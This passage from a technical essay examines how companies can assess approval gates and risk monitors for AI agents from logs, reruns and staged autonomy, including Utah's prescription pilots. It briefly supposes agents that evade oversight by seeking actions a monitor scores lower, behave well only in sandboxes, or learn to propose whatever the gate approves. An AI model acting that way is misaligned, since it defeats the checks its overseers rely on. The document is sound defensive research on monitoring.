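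Their bounds are sharp if hidden influences are temporary. For example, a brief flare of symptoms may affect the treatment at one visit and the patient's next recorded state, but it can affect anything later only through that state. Approval logs will often violate this condition. If a developer knows that a database is live, that fact affects every decision they make about it during the session, as well as the damage each command could do.

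### The same tasks with and without a gate

A log made without a gate contains no refusals, so it doesn't show how the agent reacts to them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that such logs cannot determine how well a gate would work. Two agents might behave identically until they are blocked, after which one ends safely and the other proposes a new violation. Their ungated logs would be the same, so no analysis of those logs could tell the company which agent it has.

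Ray also ran 389 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair had the same task and the same attempted attack, but only one had a gate. The outcome was whether the attack succeeded.

| | Heavy gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
| Attack succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |

The heavy gate clearly reduced successful attacks, from 38 to 9, but in a larger run it did so by blocking 78% of all calls. The light gate's net reduction of seven could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). An assessor who counted only the attacks the light gate prevented would put its benefit at 29 instead of seven.

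Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that sent the agent down a different path. Some of them may just be variation between runs. An earlier ungated run of the same 389 episodes had 45 successful attacks, compared with 38 in the later one, so at least seven outcomes changed without a gate. The heavy gate's five cases are too few to rule out such variation. The light gate's 22 are better evidence, but only a second ungated run, paired in the same way, could show how many of them the gate caused.

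In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) forked coding agents' runs partway through, rebuilt the environment at that point, and continued each run once with a different model and once, as a control, with the original. The study used about 900 runs in all. When the model was switched early, 74% to 77% of runs departed from the log at the next action, compared with 6% to 35% of the controls. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps matched what the agent did.

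The study switched models and did not test gates, but a gate's refusal also changes what the agent reads before it acts again. After the first step where a new gate would have decided differently, the rest of the logged episode is a poor guide to what would have happened.

### Replaying a log to the first difference

Zhao and colleagues study a setting in which a second model, the monitor, gives each proposed tool call a risk score, and a gate acts on the score. A stopping gate ends the episode at the first call that scores above a threshold. A retry gate blocks such a call and lets the agent try something else. They use each logged episode only up to the point where the old and new gates first make different decisions.

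To assess a proposed gate, the analyst applies its rule to the recorded scores, in order, until it would decide differently from the gate that produced the log. Each episode then falls into one of three groups:

- **Agreeing.** The two gates never differ, so the recorded outcome is also the outcome under the new gate.
- **Stopped.** The new gate ends the episode. Harm before the stop counts, and the company declares in advance how it will value what follows.
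- **Continuing.** The new gate changes something and the agent carries on, so the log does not show what happens next.

The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of the three contributions:

P(harm) = P(agreeing and harm) + P(stopped and harm) + P(continuing and harm).

The log provides the first term, and also the second once the company has declared the value of a stop. The third term requires bounds, similar logged cases, or new runs.

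The paper illustrates this with a four-step episode whose calls score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The current gate runs every call, and the proposed gate has a threshold of 0.94, so they first differ at the third call. If the proposed gate ended the episode there, it would prevent harm from the fourth call but not from the second. A log that records only whether the episode included harm doesn't show which call caused it. If the proposed gate instead let the agent retry, the agent would act after a refusal that the log does not contain, so the log alone can only bound the result.

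### The assumptions behind replay

Replay requires that nothing changes except the gate. A provider that updates the model behind an unchanged name would break this assumption. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of such an update by giving a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes. The new model reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all 99, but only two after a change in the software settings used to run it. An old log alone therefore provides almost no information about a new model's episodes.

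The analyst must also be able to rerun both gates' rules on the recorded inputs and get the same decisions. A threshold on a recorded score meets this requirement, but a human reviewer does not, and neither does a gate that gives different decisions on the same input. Claude Code's gate was inconsistent in this way when Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions three times. If a gate uses randomness, the log must include the random seed.

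The declared value of a stop can be the weakest part of the calculation. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replayed a stopping gate on 1,000 logged episodes and predicted harm in 3.9% of them, assuming that a stopped episode causes no further harm. The gate would have stopped 372 of those episodes before any harm. A user might finish such a task by hand, or start a new session and make the same mistake. If a share p of the 372 later led to harm, the total harm rate would be

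3.9% + 37.2% × p,

which exceeds 10% once p passes 0.16. Nothing in the log shows what p is. Zhao and colleagues state openly that they declared this value and did not test it for harm.

With that value fixed, the prediction was fairly accurate. Harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live episodes with the gate running, which was within three percentage points of the prediction, the margin the researchers had set beforehand. That margin was generous, since it was nearly as large as the harm rate. In a second test, with an agent that changes airline bookings, replay predicted a harm rate of 46.25% and the live rate was 46.17%. A three-point margin was generous there too, because the gate reduced harm by only about five points.

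### Stricter gates and looser gates

A log from a permissive gate can be enough to assess a stricter stopping gate, but a log from a strict gate only bounds the harm under a looser one. Suppose a company logs 1,000 episodes with a stopping gate whose threshold is 0.99, and considers lowering the threshold to 0.94. If an episode has no call that scores between 0.94 and 0.99, the change would not affect it. Otherwise, the log shows everything the agent did before the first such call, which is where the stricter gate would stop it. The analyst can therefore calculate the harm under the lower threshold as a single number rather than a range.

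Now suppose the log comes from the gate with the 0.94 threshold, and the company wants to raise the threshold to 0.99. Say 20 of the 1,000 episodes included harm, and 100 harmless ones ended at a call that scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The looser gate would have let those 100 continue, and from none to all of them might have led to harm. The harm rate under the looser gate is therefore between 2% and 12%.

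Removing the overseer loosens approval as much as possible, which is why the interval for the running example was so wide. Many companies will want to loosen it, because approval steps are slow and annoying.

A stricter gate is easy to assess only if a refusal ends the episode. With a retry gate, the agent continues after a refusal, and the log doesn't show what it would have done after refusals that only the stricter gate would make. Claude Code has a retry gate, so replaying logs alone would usually not be enough to assess a stricter version.

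Zhao and colleagues advise companies to collect logs with the most permissive gate that is safe. Their own gate let every call run, which was acceptable because the agent worked in a sandbox. For an agent with access to real systems, a more permissive gate produces a more informative log but lets more harm through, as a lenient reviewer does.

### What the log has to record

Failing to log harm at each step can more than double the harm rate that a company has to report. Zhao and colleagues replayed a stopping gate on 300 episodes and calculated the highest harm rate consistent with the log at 95% confidence. It was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when the log recorded only whether each episode included harm.

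The difference comes from harm that the gate would have prevented. With harm recorded at each step, 12 episodes counted as harmful under the new gate. Without step-level records, the analyst had to assume that any harm in a stopped episode came before the stop, and the count rose to 37. A longer log doesn't remove the difference, because the extra episodes lack the same records. With 1,000 episodes, the limit was 5.1% with step-level records and 11.1% without them.

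The researchers prove a general rule for stopping gates. A log is sufficient if any two episodes with identical records would contribute the same amount to the total. If two such episodes contribute different amounts, as in the four-step example, there are possible populations of episodes with different harm rates and the same log. Their experiments suggest which fields matter in practice:

| Field | What it is for | When the log can omit it |
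|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score for each call | Finding where the gates first differ | The monitor gives the same scores when rerun |
| Harm at each step | Telling whether harm came before a stop | A fixed checker can work it out from the recorded calls |
| Cost at each step | Adding up costs before a stop | Another field determines it |
| Agent's inputs, random seeds and software settings | Rerunning the agent | The new rule uses only other recorded fields |

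In the airline test, the bookings database depended only on the agent's calls, so running the checker on the logged calls recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 episodes. Damage to a real production system may be much harder to date afterwards.

Rerunning part of an episode requires a more detailed log. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and decision about what to do next, which are the points where a rerun could turn out differently. For each, it saves the input, output, model version and sampling settings. Recording added a median of 23 millionths of a second per call, so speed is not a good reason to log less.

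An engineer can then rerun some steps with new code and use the recorded outputs for the others. In one of the paper's six test incidents, a trading tool treated a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock on a request for about $1,000. The corrected tool blocked the sale when the engineers ran it on the recorded request. A test that used recorded outputs for every step gave the same result for both versions of the tool because neither one ran.

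Chawla and Koul used simulated models in all six incidents, so they tested the mechanism but not how well it handles a real model's variability. They also point out that replay can fail when a step reads a clock or a changing database, since the same recorded input can then give a different result, and when developers forget to mark a step for recording, since that step then runs live without any warning.

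### Rerunning the episodes that continue

For a retry gate, the analyst can restore the sandbox to its state just before the first refusal, refuse the call, and let the agent continue. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 logged episodes of an agent using a command line. They defined harm as the agent breaking one of four rules, for example by accessing the network or changing files outside its working folders. They assessed two retry gates, each allowing two retries.

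The lenient gate would have blocked something in 14% of the logged episodes, and the strict gate in 41%. The researchers reran those episodes from saved states. They also ran each gate live on the same 7,200 tasks, and recorded their predictions before looking at the live results.

| Share of episodes with harm | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
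| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The strict gate agreed with the log in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 included harm. In another 92, its first block would have come at the final step, leaving the agent no chance to retry, and 23 of those already included harm. In the other 2,837, the agent could continue after the first block. If all of these had led to harm, the total would have been 3,247 of 7,200 episodes, or 45.1%. In the reruns, 730 of them did, bringing the total to 1,140, or 15.8%.

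About 310 of the 2,837 included harm before the refusal. Of the roughly 2,530 others, about one in six caused harm after it. An analyst who assumed that a refusal prevents any later harm would have missed these cases.

The researchers had decided to approve a gate only if they could show, at 95% confidence, that harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and that the agent succeeded at its assigned task in at least 37%. From the log alone, they could not decide on either gate. With the reruns, they approved the strict gate and rejected the lenient one, which matched the decisions from the live results.

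Shortcuts that avoid the reruns did worse:

| Shortcut | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each refusal as the end of the episode | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Delete the blocked calls and keep the rest of the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Live runs, for comparison | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Taken at face value, estimates that treat a refusal as the end of the episode would have led to approving the lenient gate, which should be rejected based on the live results. They would also have led to rejecting the strict gate, because they count a task as failed even if the agent completed it after a refusal. Deleting the blocked calls happened to give the right decision on both gates, but it overstated harm by more than two percentage points each time.

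The reruns understated harm by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points for both gates and in two similar experiments. For the two gates, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero, so the bias is probably real. It did not change these decisions, but an assessor should allow for it when a gate's harm rate is close to the limit.

### How many reruns are needed

An analyst can rerun a random sample of the episodes that continue and use it to estimate the rest, as in an audit of refused actions. Let m be the share of episodes that the log leaves open, p their harm rate, and q the overall harm rate. To certify that q is below a limit q\*, the analyst has to show that p is below p + (q\* − q)/m, the harm rate among open episodes at which the overall rate would reach the limit.

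Zhao and colleagues prove that a test with a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a gate and a 90% chance of certifying a safe one needs, on average, at least

kl(0.9, 0.05) / kl(p, p + (q\* − q)/m)

reruns, where kl(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily data can tell a rate of a from a rate of b. For a live test that doesn't use the log, the denominator is kl(q, q\*). With the strict gate's figures, where m is about 35% and p about 17%, the minimum is about 15 reruns or 96 live episodes. Reruns need fewer episodes because every one of them bears on the open question, whereas most live episodes repeat what the log already shows. The success requirement needs many more of both, because the strict gate only just met it.

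In the experiment, the reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% as many as the two full live tests. A smaller live test, just large enough to make both decisions correctly at least 90% of the time, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. But collecting the log had taken another 102,779 calls, so the reruns saved money only because the log already existed, as it usually does for a company with a deployed agent.

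Storing the saved states also took 441 gigabytes, because the researchers saved the sandbox before every call that scored above a low threshold, 16,456 times in all. They later showed that 6,332 of these states would have been enough to assess harm under any threshold in the range. The first call blocked by a gate with a fixed threshold always scores higher than every earlier call in the episode, so only the states saved before such calls are needed as starting points.

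Restoring the right state matters when testing an agent from partway through a task. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps before a second agent took over, and the second agent caused harm in 11.5% of runs. Its harm rate was about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, but 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace. Testing from a clean workspace would therefore have overstated the second agent's harm rate by about half.

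Suppose an open episode's chance of harm in a restored run can differ from its chance in the live run by up to γ. The estimate of the overall rate can then be off by up to m × γ. If m × γ is at least as large as the gap between q and q\*, no number of reruns can reliably certify the gate. For the strict gate, γ would have to reach about 26 percentage points for this to happen.

Coding sandboxes seem easy to restore. Gonuguntla rebuilt them by rerunning the logged commands, and every return code matched the original in 707 of 708 cases. However, Zhao and colleagues compared only the files, and neither check covers an outside service that has changed since the original run.

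### Agents that know about the gate

Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the new gate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running 400 tasks twice, once with a stopping gate that the agent's instructions did not mention and once with the gate announced. The unannounced gate ended 153 episodes and the announced one ended 181, a difference of seven percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Replaying a log from an agent whose instructions did not mention the gate would have underestimated how often the announced gate intervenes.

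The announcement did not change the amount of harm, which occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes in both conditions and also with no gate. The result does not show that the agent was thinking about the gate, since any extra text in its instructions might have changed its behaviour, but it does rule out using the old log for this purpose. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could cause the same problem without any announcement, by learning from earlier refusals.

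None of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested were trying to evade oversight. They all came from one family of open-weight models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and worked in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline. An agent that was trying to evade oversight might respond to a refusal by looking for a harmful action that the monitor scores lower. Reruns would capture that response only if the agent behaved the same way in a restored sandbox as in real use, and an agent that could tell the two apart might behave well in the sandbox.

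## Deciding what to permit, and retraining on approved actions

Under graduated autonomy, a company relaxes its approval requirements as an AI agent shows it is reliable. This is attractive because nobody can check every step of a long task. But the company has to decide what counts as evidence of reliability, and a good record on approved actions justifies less autonomy than it seems to.

### What a good record supports

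The log in the running example gives the company good reason to keep the present gate unchanged, if a harm rate under oversight of 0.097% is acceptable and the agent and the tasks stay the same. The log provides almost no evidence about whether to start permitting the 3,000 actions that the gate refused.

The same record could come from an agent that proposed 97 harmful actions or one that proposed 3,097, so a company that relaxed approval because of this record alone would treat very different agents alike. Agents under the strictest approval rules tend to have the cleanest records, so the company could relax approval for them first, even though it has the least evidence about what they would do under looser rules.

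A good record justifies dropping approval for kinds of action that the overseer never refuses. Suppose the overseer approved all 20,000 commands that only list files, and none caused harm. No outcomes are missing, and with 95% confidence at most 0.015% of such commands are harmful. Dropping approval for these commands would not change which ones run, provided the agent keeps proposing the same ones, and reviewers could pay more attention to other actions. Even a few refusals weaken the case, because the outcomes of refused commands are unknown. If the overseer had refused 200 of the 20,000, all 200 might have been harmful, or 1% of the total.

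### Three rules for deciding with an interval

Suppose the company accepts the earlier assumption that refused actions are between 1 and 20 times as risky as approved ones, so that between 0.1% and 2% of them are harmful. Suppose also that a harmless action is worth 1 unit and a harmful one costs 50. If an action is harmful with probability q, permitting it is worth on average

(1 − q) − 50 × q = 1 − 51 × q.

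Refusing it is worth 0, so permitting it is better if q is below 1/51, or 1.96%. The interval from 0.1% to 2% includes values above and below this threshold, so the company needs a rule for choosing between permitting and refusing.

| Decision on the 3,000 refused actions | Value if 0.1% are harmful | Value if 2% are harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 2,847 |
| Permit a random 97.9% | 2,788 | −59 | 59 |
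| Permit all | 2,847 | −60 | 60 |

**The limit rule** permits the actions only if the upper bound on harm is within a limit set in advance. It is convenient for regulators because it doesn't require them to put a value on harm. But the result depends on what the limit applies to. If the limit is 0.5% of all proposed actions, the company can permit everything, because the upper bound on the harm rate would then be 0.157%. If the limit is 0.15%, it can permit at most 2,650 of the 3,000. If the limit is 1% of the refused actions themselves, it can permit none. The rule also ignores benefits, so a company could refuse very useful actions or permit worthless ones.

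**The worst-case rule** chooses the decision whose worst possible result is best. Permitting any of these actions could lose money on average and refusing them cannot, so the company refuses them all. It avoids a possible loss of 60 units by giving up a possible gain of 2,847. A small change in the cost of harm can reverse this decision. If a harmful action cost 48 units instead of 50, permitting an action would gain at least 0.02 units on average, and the company would permit them all.

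**The regret rule** compares each decision with the best one the company could have made had it known q. Let s be the share of actions that the company permits. If q is 0.1%, permitting everything would have been best, and the regret per action is (1 − s) × 0.949. If q is 2%, refusing everything would have been best, and the regret is s × 0.02. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

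s = 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.02) ≈ 97.9%.

This share depends heavily on the inputs. If a harmful action cost 500 units instead of 50, the company would permit only about 5%. If the cost stayed at 50 but the company assumed nothing about refused actions, so that q could be anything from 0 to 1, it would permit about 2%.

We think the regret rule is the most sensible of the three in this example, because the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. The limit rule makes more sense for harms that a company has no right to trade against its own convenience, such as leaking other people's medical records.

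### Learning from what the company permits

Permitting 97.9% of the actions at random hardly differs from permitting all of them, and the 62 still refused are no more dangerous than the others. Choosing at random hedges against being wrong about q and provides outcomes that the company can use to estimate q for the next batch.

The company could learn enough from a much smaller trial. If it permits 152 actions chosen at random and all prove harmless, it can conclude with 95% confidence that q is below the break-even point of 1.96%. Even if q is 2%, the company loses only about 3 units on average in the trial.

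Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out how much to experiment when mistakes made while learning also count. In Wei's model, all cases have the same unknown chance of success, and the decision-maker sees an outcome only after accepting a case. A success earns 1 − c, a failure loses c, and a rejection earns nothing. If the chance of success were known, the best policy would be to accept when it exceeded c. For the prices used here, c is 50/51.

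When the chance of success is unknown, the decision-maker learns nothing about it from rejecting a case, so if rejecting is the best choice now, it will still be the best choice next time. Wei proves that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept every case until the estimated chance of success falls to a stopping point, and to reject every case from then on. The stopping point starts lower and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. The policy is more lenient at first because early outcomes can improve many later decisions.

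Suppose the harm rate of the refused actions is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Permitting a single action then loses 0.3 units on average, so a company that considered only the next action would always refuse. If it instead permits 100 of the 3,000 actions, and permits the rest only if none of the 100 was harmful, it loses 30 units on average in the trial but gains about 1,200 overall.

Wei also considers a decision-maker who cares only about the average reward over an unlimited future. The best policies then always accept with some positive probability, however bad the results so far, because a finite number of losses does not change the long-run average. This result is a poor guide for a company that could not survive one of those losses.

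Irreversible harm changes the answer in the running example too. If a harmful action causes a loss of 10,000 units, the break-even point is about 0.01%. Even the lowest harm rate in the interval is ten times that, so the company would refuse everything under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule. A live trial would not help, because showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 actions, and if the true rate were 0.1%, about 30 of them would do irreversible damage.

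A company that refuses an action can also permit it later, but some permitted actions cannot be undone, such as an agent publishing a customer database. It is better to learn about such actions by running them in a sandbox or having experts review them than by permitting them.

### Changing a rule only where the bounds show no loss

A company can loosen its gate without permitting everything. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) developed a method that changes an existing rule only where the change would cause no loss even in the worst case. They wanted to improve the Public Safety Assessment, the bail risk score from the Wisconsin trial.

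The score uses fixed rules, so the same facts always lead to the same recommendation. It flags a risk of new violent crime when a person's points add up to at least 4. Someone over 20 gets 2 points for a current violent offence, 1 for a pending charge and 1 for a previous conviction, so a person with all three is always flagged. No data show what would happen if the score didn't flag such people, and reweighting the existing cases can't supply that data. A gate that always gives the same answer to the same input has this problem too.

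The method has three steps:

1. Assume some limit on how outcomes can vary between similar cases.
2. Find every value of a new rule that fits the data and this assumption.
3. Choose the rule whose lowest possible value is highest.

The existing rule is always one of the candidates, and its value can be measured from the data, so the chosen rule can't be worse than the existing one if the assumption is true. With limited data, the guarantee only limits the probability of choosing a worse rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe their method as minimising the worst-case regret. This matches the three steps if regret means the shortfall from the existing rule, whereas the regret rule above uses the shortfall from the best possible decision.

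A cautious rule can still differ from current practice. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) explains that it does so when the gains visible in the data outweigh the worst extrapolation allowed by the assumption about unseen cases. Departures are more likely when the new cutoff is close to the old one or when that assumption is tighter.

Suppose a gate refuses every action with a risk score above 0.90, and 1% of the approved actions just below that score are harmful. Suppose the company also assumes that the harm rate rises by at most half a percentage point for each 0.01 increase in the score. It can then raise the threshold to about 0.92, where the highest possible harm rate reaches the break-even point of 1.96%. If the company allows for a rise twice as fast, it can raise the threshold only to about 0.91.

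The higher threshold is "safe" only in a narrow sense, since it would let more harm through. The method allows this because the harmless actions are worth more in total. The guarantee covers the average over all actions, so one group of users could be worse off. The guarantee fails if the harm rate jumps just above the old threshold, which could happen if the gate gives its highest scores to a different kind of action.

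In the bail data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the rule could safely flag fewer people as at risk of new violent crime if the weight assigned to such a crime was low enough. When the weight was high, their method returned the existing rule. The data were too noisy to support any change to the overall recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. A company with little data about refusals will probably find that the method often leaves its own gate unchanged.

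### Utah's staged approval of prescriptions

Utah is relaxing approval in stages for an AI that prescribes acne treatments. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved the system, made by Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The one-year pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

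| Stage | Physician's role | What the records can establish |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Agreement between physician and AI, and outcomes of approved prescriptions only |
| Next stage, about 500 patients | Reviews each day's prescriptions afterwards | Outcomes of all issued prescriptions, including those the physician would have refused |
| Rest of the pilot | Reviews a weekly sample afterwards | Changes in the rate of disagreement, if the sample is random |

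Records from the stage with prior approval, like any approval log, lack outcomes for refused actions. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If physicians refuse 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and the other 96 cause no harm, between 0% and 4% of those 100 prescriptions would have been harmful. Because the sample is so small, the upper limit for future prescriptions is higher, at about 9% with 95% confidence.

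Reviewing prescriptions afterwards fills this gap, because patients receive even the treatments that the physician objects to. At the same rate of disagreement, there would be about 20 such prescriptions among 500 patients. If none of the 500 were harmed, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.6%. However, a physician who objects during the daily review may stop the treatment the next day. The outcome of the full treatment is then unknown again, so the records need to show which treatments ended early.

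According to ASCO AI in Oncology, this stage covers 500 patients, but Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes it as the first 500 prescriptions. The difference matters if patients receive several prescriptions each, because repeat prescriptions for one person are not independent evidence.

A weekly sample can show whether performance is getting worse, but only slowly. If physicians review 50 random prescriptions a week and the rate of disagreement rises from 1% to 4%, they will disagree with about two prescriptions a week instead of one every two weeks. It could take a month or more to distinguish this increase from chance.

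None of the stages can show how the AI would treat the patients it turns away. Sunil reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor, and the AI does not offer oral drugs. Even a perfect year would justify only continuing the present service, not adding severe cases or oral drugs.

Another Utah pilot relaxes review in stages, each conditional on how often physicians agree with the AI. The company Legion uses an AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that patients already take. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must approve the first 250 cases before renewal and agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. For the next 1,000 cases, which are reviewed after renewal, agreement must exceed 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

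These requirements are clearer than a general promise to relax oversight once the AI proves reliable, but an AI could fairly easily pass them by luck. One with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the 98% test about 13% of the time. Agreement is also a weak substitute for outcomes, since a physician and an AI can make the same mistake, and a physician who sees the AI's answer first may simply accept it.

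Legion must also report how many renewals its AI denies. From that number, readers can tell how much is missing from the record, but not whether the denials were right. In an earlier Utah renewal pilot, which the law firm Dinsmore describes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, so the AI can't gain autonomy in one class through a good record in another. A company could do the same for deletions, network requests and other kinds of agent action.

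### Retraining only on approved actions

Once a gate is in use, its developers will probably want to retrain it on the logged outcomes. If they use only approved actions, the next version can learn from the gate's wrongful approvals, because the resulting harm appears in the log. But it may well repeat the wrongful refusals, because the log has no outcomes for refused actions.

Bad luck can also make the gate permanently refuse actions that are worth permitting. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 kinds of action, each harmful 0.5% of the time and so well worth permitting at the earlier prices. The gate relearns after every outcome and refuses any kind whose recorded harm rate is above 1.96%. If a kind first causes harm within its first 50 actions, its recorded rate is then at least 2%, and the gate refuses it. This happens to about 22% of the kinds. Because the gate sees outcomes only for actions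 it approves, the recorded rates for these kinds never change, and it never approves them again.

The gate can recover if it approves a small random share of the actions it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a kind of action had one harm in its first 20 outcomes. Another 32 outcomes, all harmless, would bring the recorded rate below 1.96%. If the random share is 1%, collecting those outcomes takes about 3,200 proposals of that kind. Sandbox runs could supply the same evidence sooner and with less risk.

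Wei describes a more general result by Kilbertus and colleagues. Policies trained on an existing policy's data may never reach the best policy if the existing policy always gives the same decision in the same case. They can reach it if the existing policy accepts every kind of case with some probability.

Developers might also train the agent itself on approved actions. The 97 harmful approvals would then serve as examples of good behaviour unless someone removed them. The agent would also learn to propose whatever the gate approves, which is a different goal from avoiding harm.

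### When each update changes the data

An agent that learns which commands the gate approves will change what it proposes, so the next version of the gate will receive different data. Researchers call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the population whose behaviour it predicts. For example, loan applicants may change their finances, or just their paperwork, to meet a bank's criteria.

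The usual response is to retrain on the newest data and repeat. If the population responds only mildly to each change in the model, this process settles on a stable model, which fits the data it produces better than any alternative would. But the proof requires seeing everyone's outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the lender sees only the outcomes of accepted applicants.

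In their example, 10% of applicants belong to one group and 90% to another. Everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single setting. At zero, the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, and the lender accepts them all. Raising the setting increases the predicted chance for the small group and lowers it for the large one, so the lender rejects the large group.

If the lender saw outcomes for everyone, the best setting would be zero. But a lender that starts with any higher setting sees only the small group, whose members all repay. Retraining therefore pushes the setting to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, even though they would all have repaid. The applicants never change their behaviour, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. The example is extreme because the model is too simple to predict that everyone repays, but it shows that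 retraining on accepted cases can end as far from the right model as the settings allow.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the rejected applicants in the training data. For accepted applicants, the model learns from the real outcome. For each rejected applicant, the analyst assumes that the chance of repayment lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and uses a smooth version of the worst-case loss:

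loss if the outcome is 0 + log(e^(l × Δ) + e^(u × Δ)),

where Δ is the loss if the outcome is 1 minus the loss if it is 0. This is never smaller than the true expected loss, as long as the limits are correct.

They prove that repeated retraining with this loss eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, although it might not settle on one model. The distance is at most κ/(1 − η). Here κ is the largest gap that a single update can open between the robust model and one trained on all outcomes, and η, which must be below 1, measures how strongly the population reacts to a new model. For a standard logistic model, the limit on κ is proportional to

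(share of cases rejected) × (average width of the limits for those cases).

The same product gives the width of the bounds on a would-be harm rate. In the running example, that width is 3 percentage points with no assumption about refused actions. Assuming their harm rate is between 0.1% and 2% reduces the width to 0.057 points, which makes this part of the guarantee about 50 times as tight.

The accepted cases can set limits on a rejected applicant's chance of repaying if similar applicants have similar chances. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. A rejected applicant one unit away from accepted applicants who repay half the time then has a chance between 35% and 65%. As successive models accept different applicants, the analyst can compare each rejected applicant with more accepted ones, and the limits narrow.

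Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, credit scores rose or fell in response to the model. The average width of the limits for rejected applicants dropped quickly from 100 percentage points to about 10 and then to 8. Among the methods that lacked full outcomes, the robust method ended closest to the stable model and performed nearly as well as a model trained on every outcome. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the limits gave almost the same results as training only on the latest accepted applicants, presumably because the older data also lacked rejected applicants.

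The method was not very sensitive to the assumed rate of change. When the researchers used a value 50% too high or too low, the final loss was still 0.336 to three decimal places. Setting the rate too low brought the model closer to the stable one, but the limits might then exclude the truth for some applicants, which would void the guarantee. These results come from a simulation in which the true rate of change was known. Valdrighi and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable model can be far from the best one.

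For a safety gate, "worst case" could be misleading because it refers to prediction error, not harm. If the limits for a group of refused actions are 0% and 100%, a model that can fit that group separately would predict a 50% chance of harm, and the gate would keep refusing them. If the limits are 0.1% and 2%, a model trained with the smooth loss would predict about 1.1%, which is below the break-even point of 1.96%, so the gate would start permitting actions whose harm rate might be 2%. A company that wants to be cautious about harm should compare the upper limit with the break-even point.

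The assumed rate of change is also hard to check. When a model accepts everyone above a fixed score and nobody below it, the lender can't tell from the accepted cases alone how quickly repayment changes among the rejected ones. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the rate from a small set of applicants whom the lender had accepted at random.
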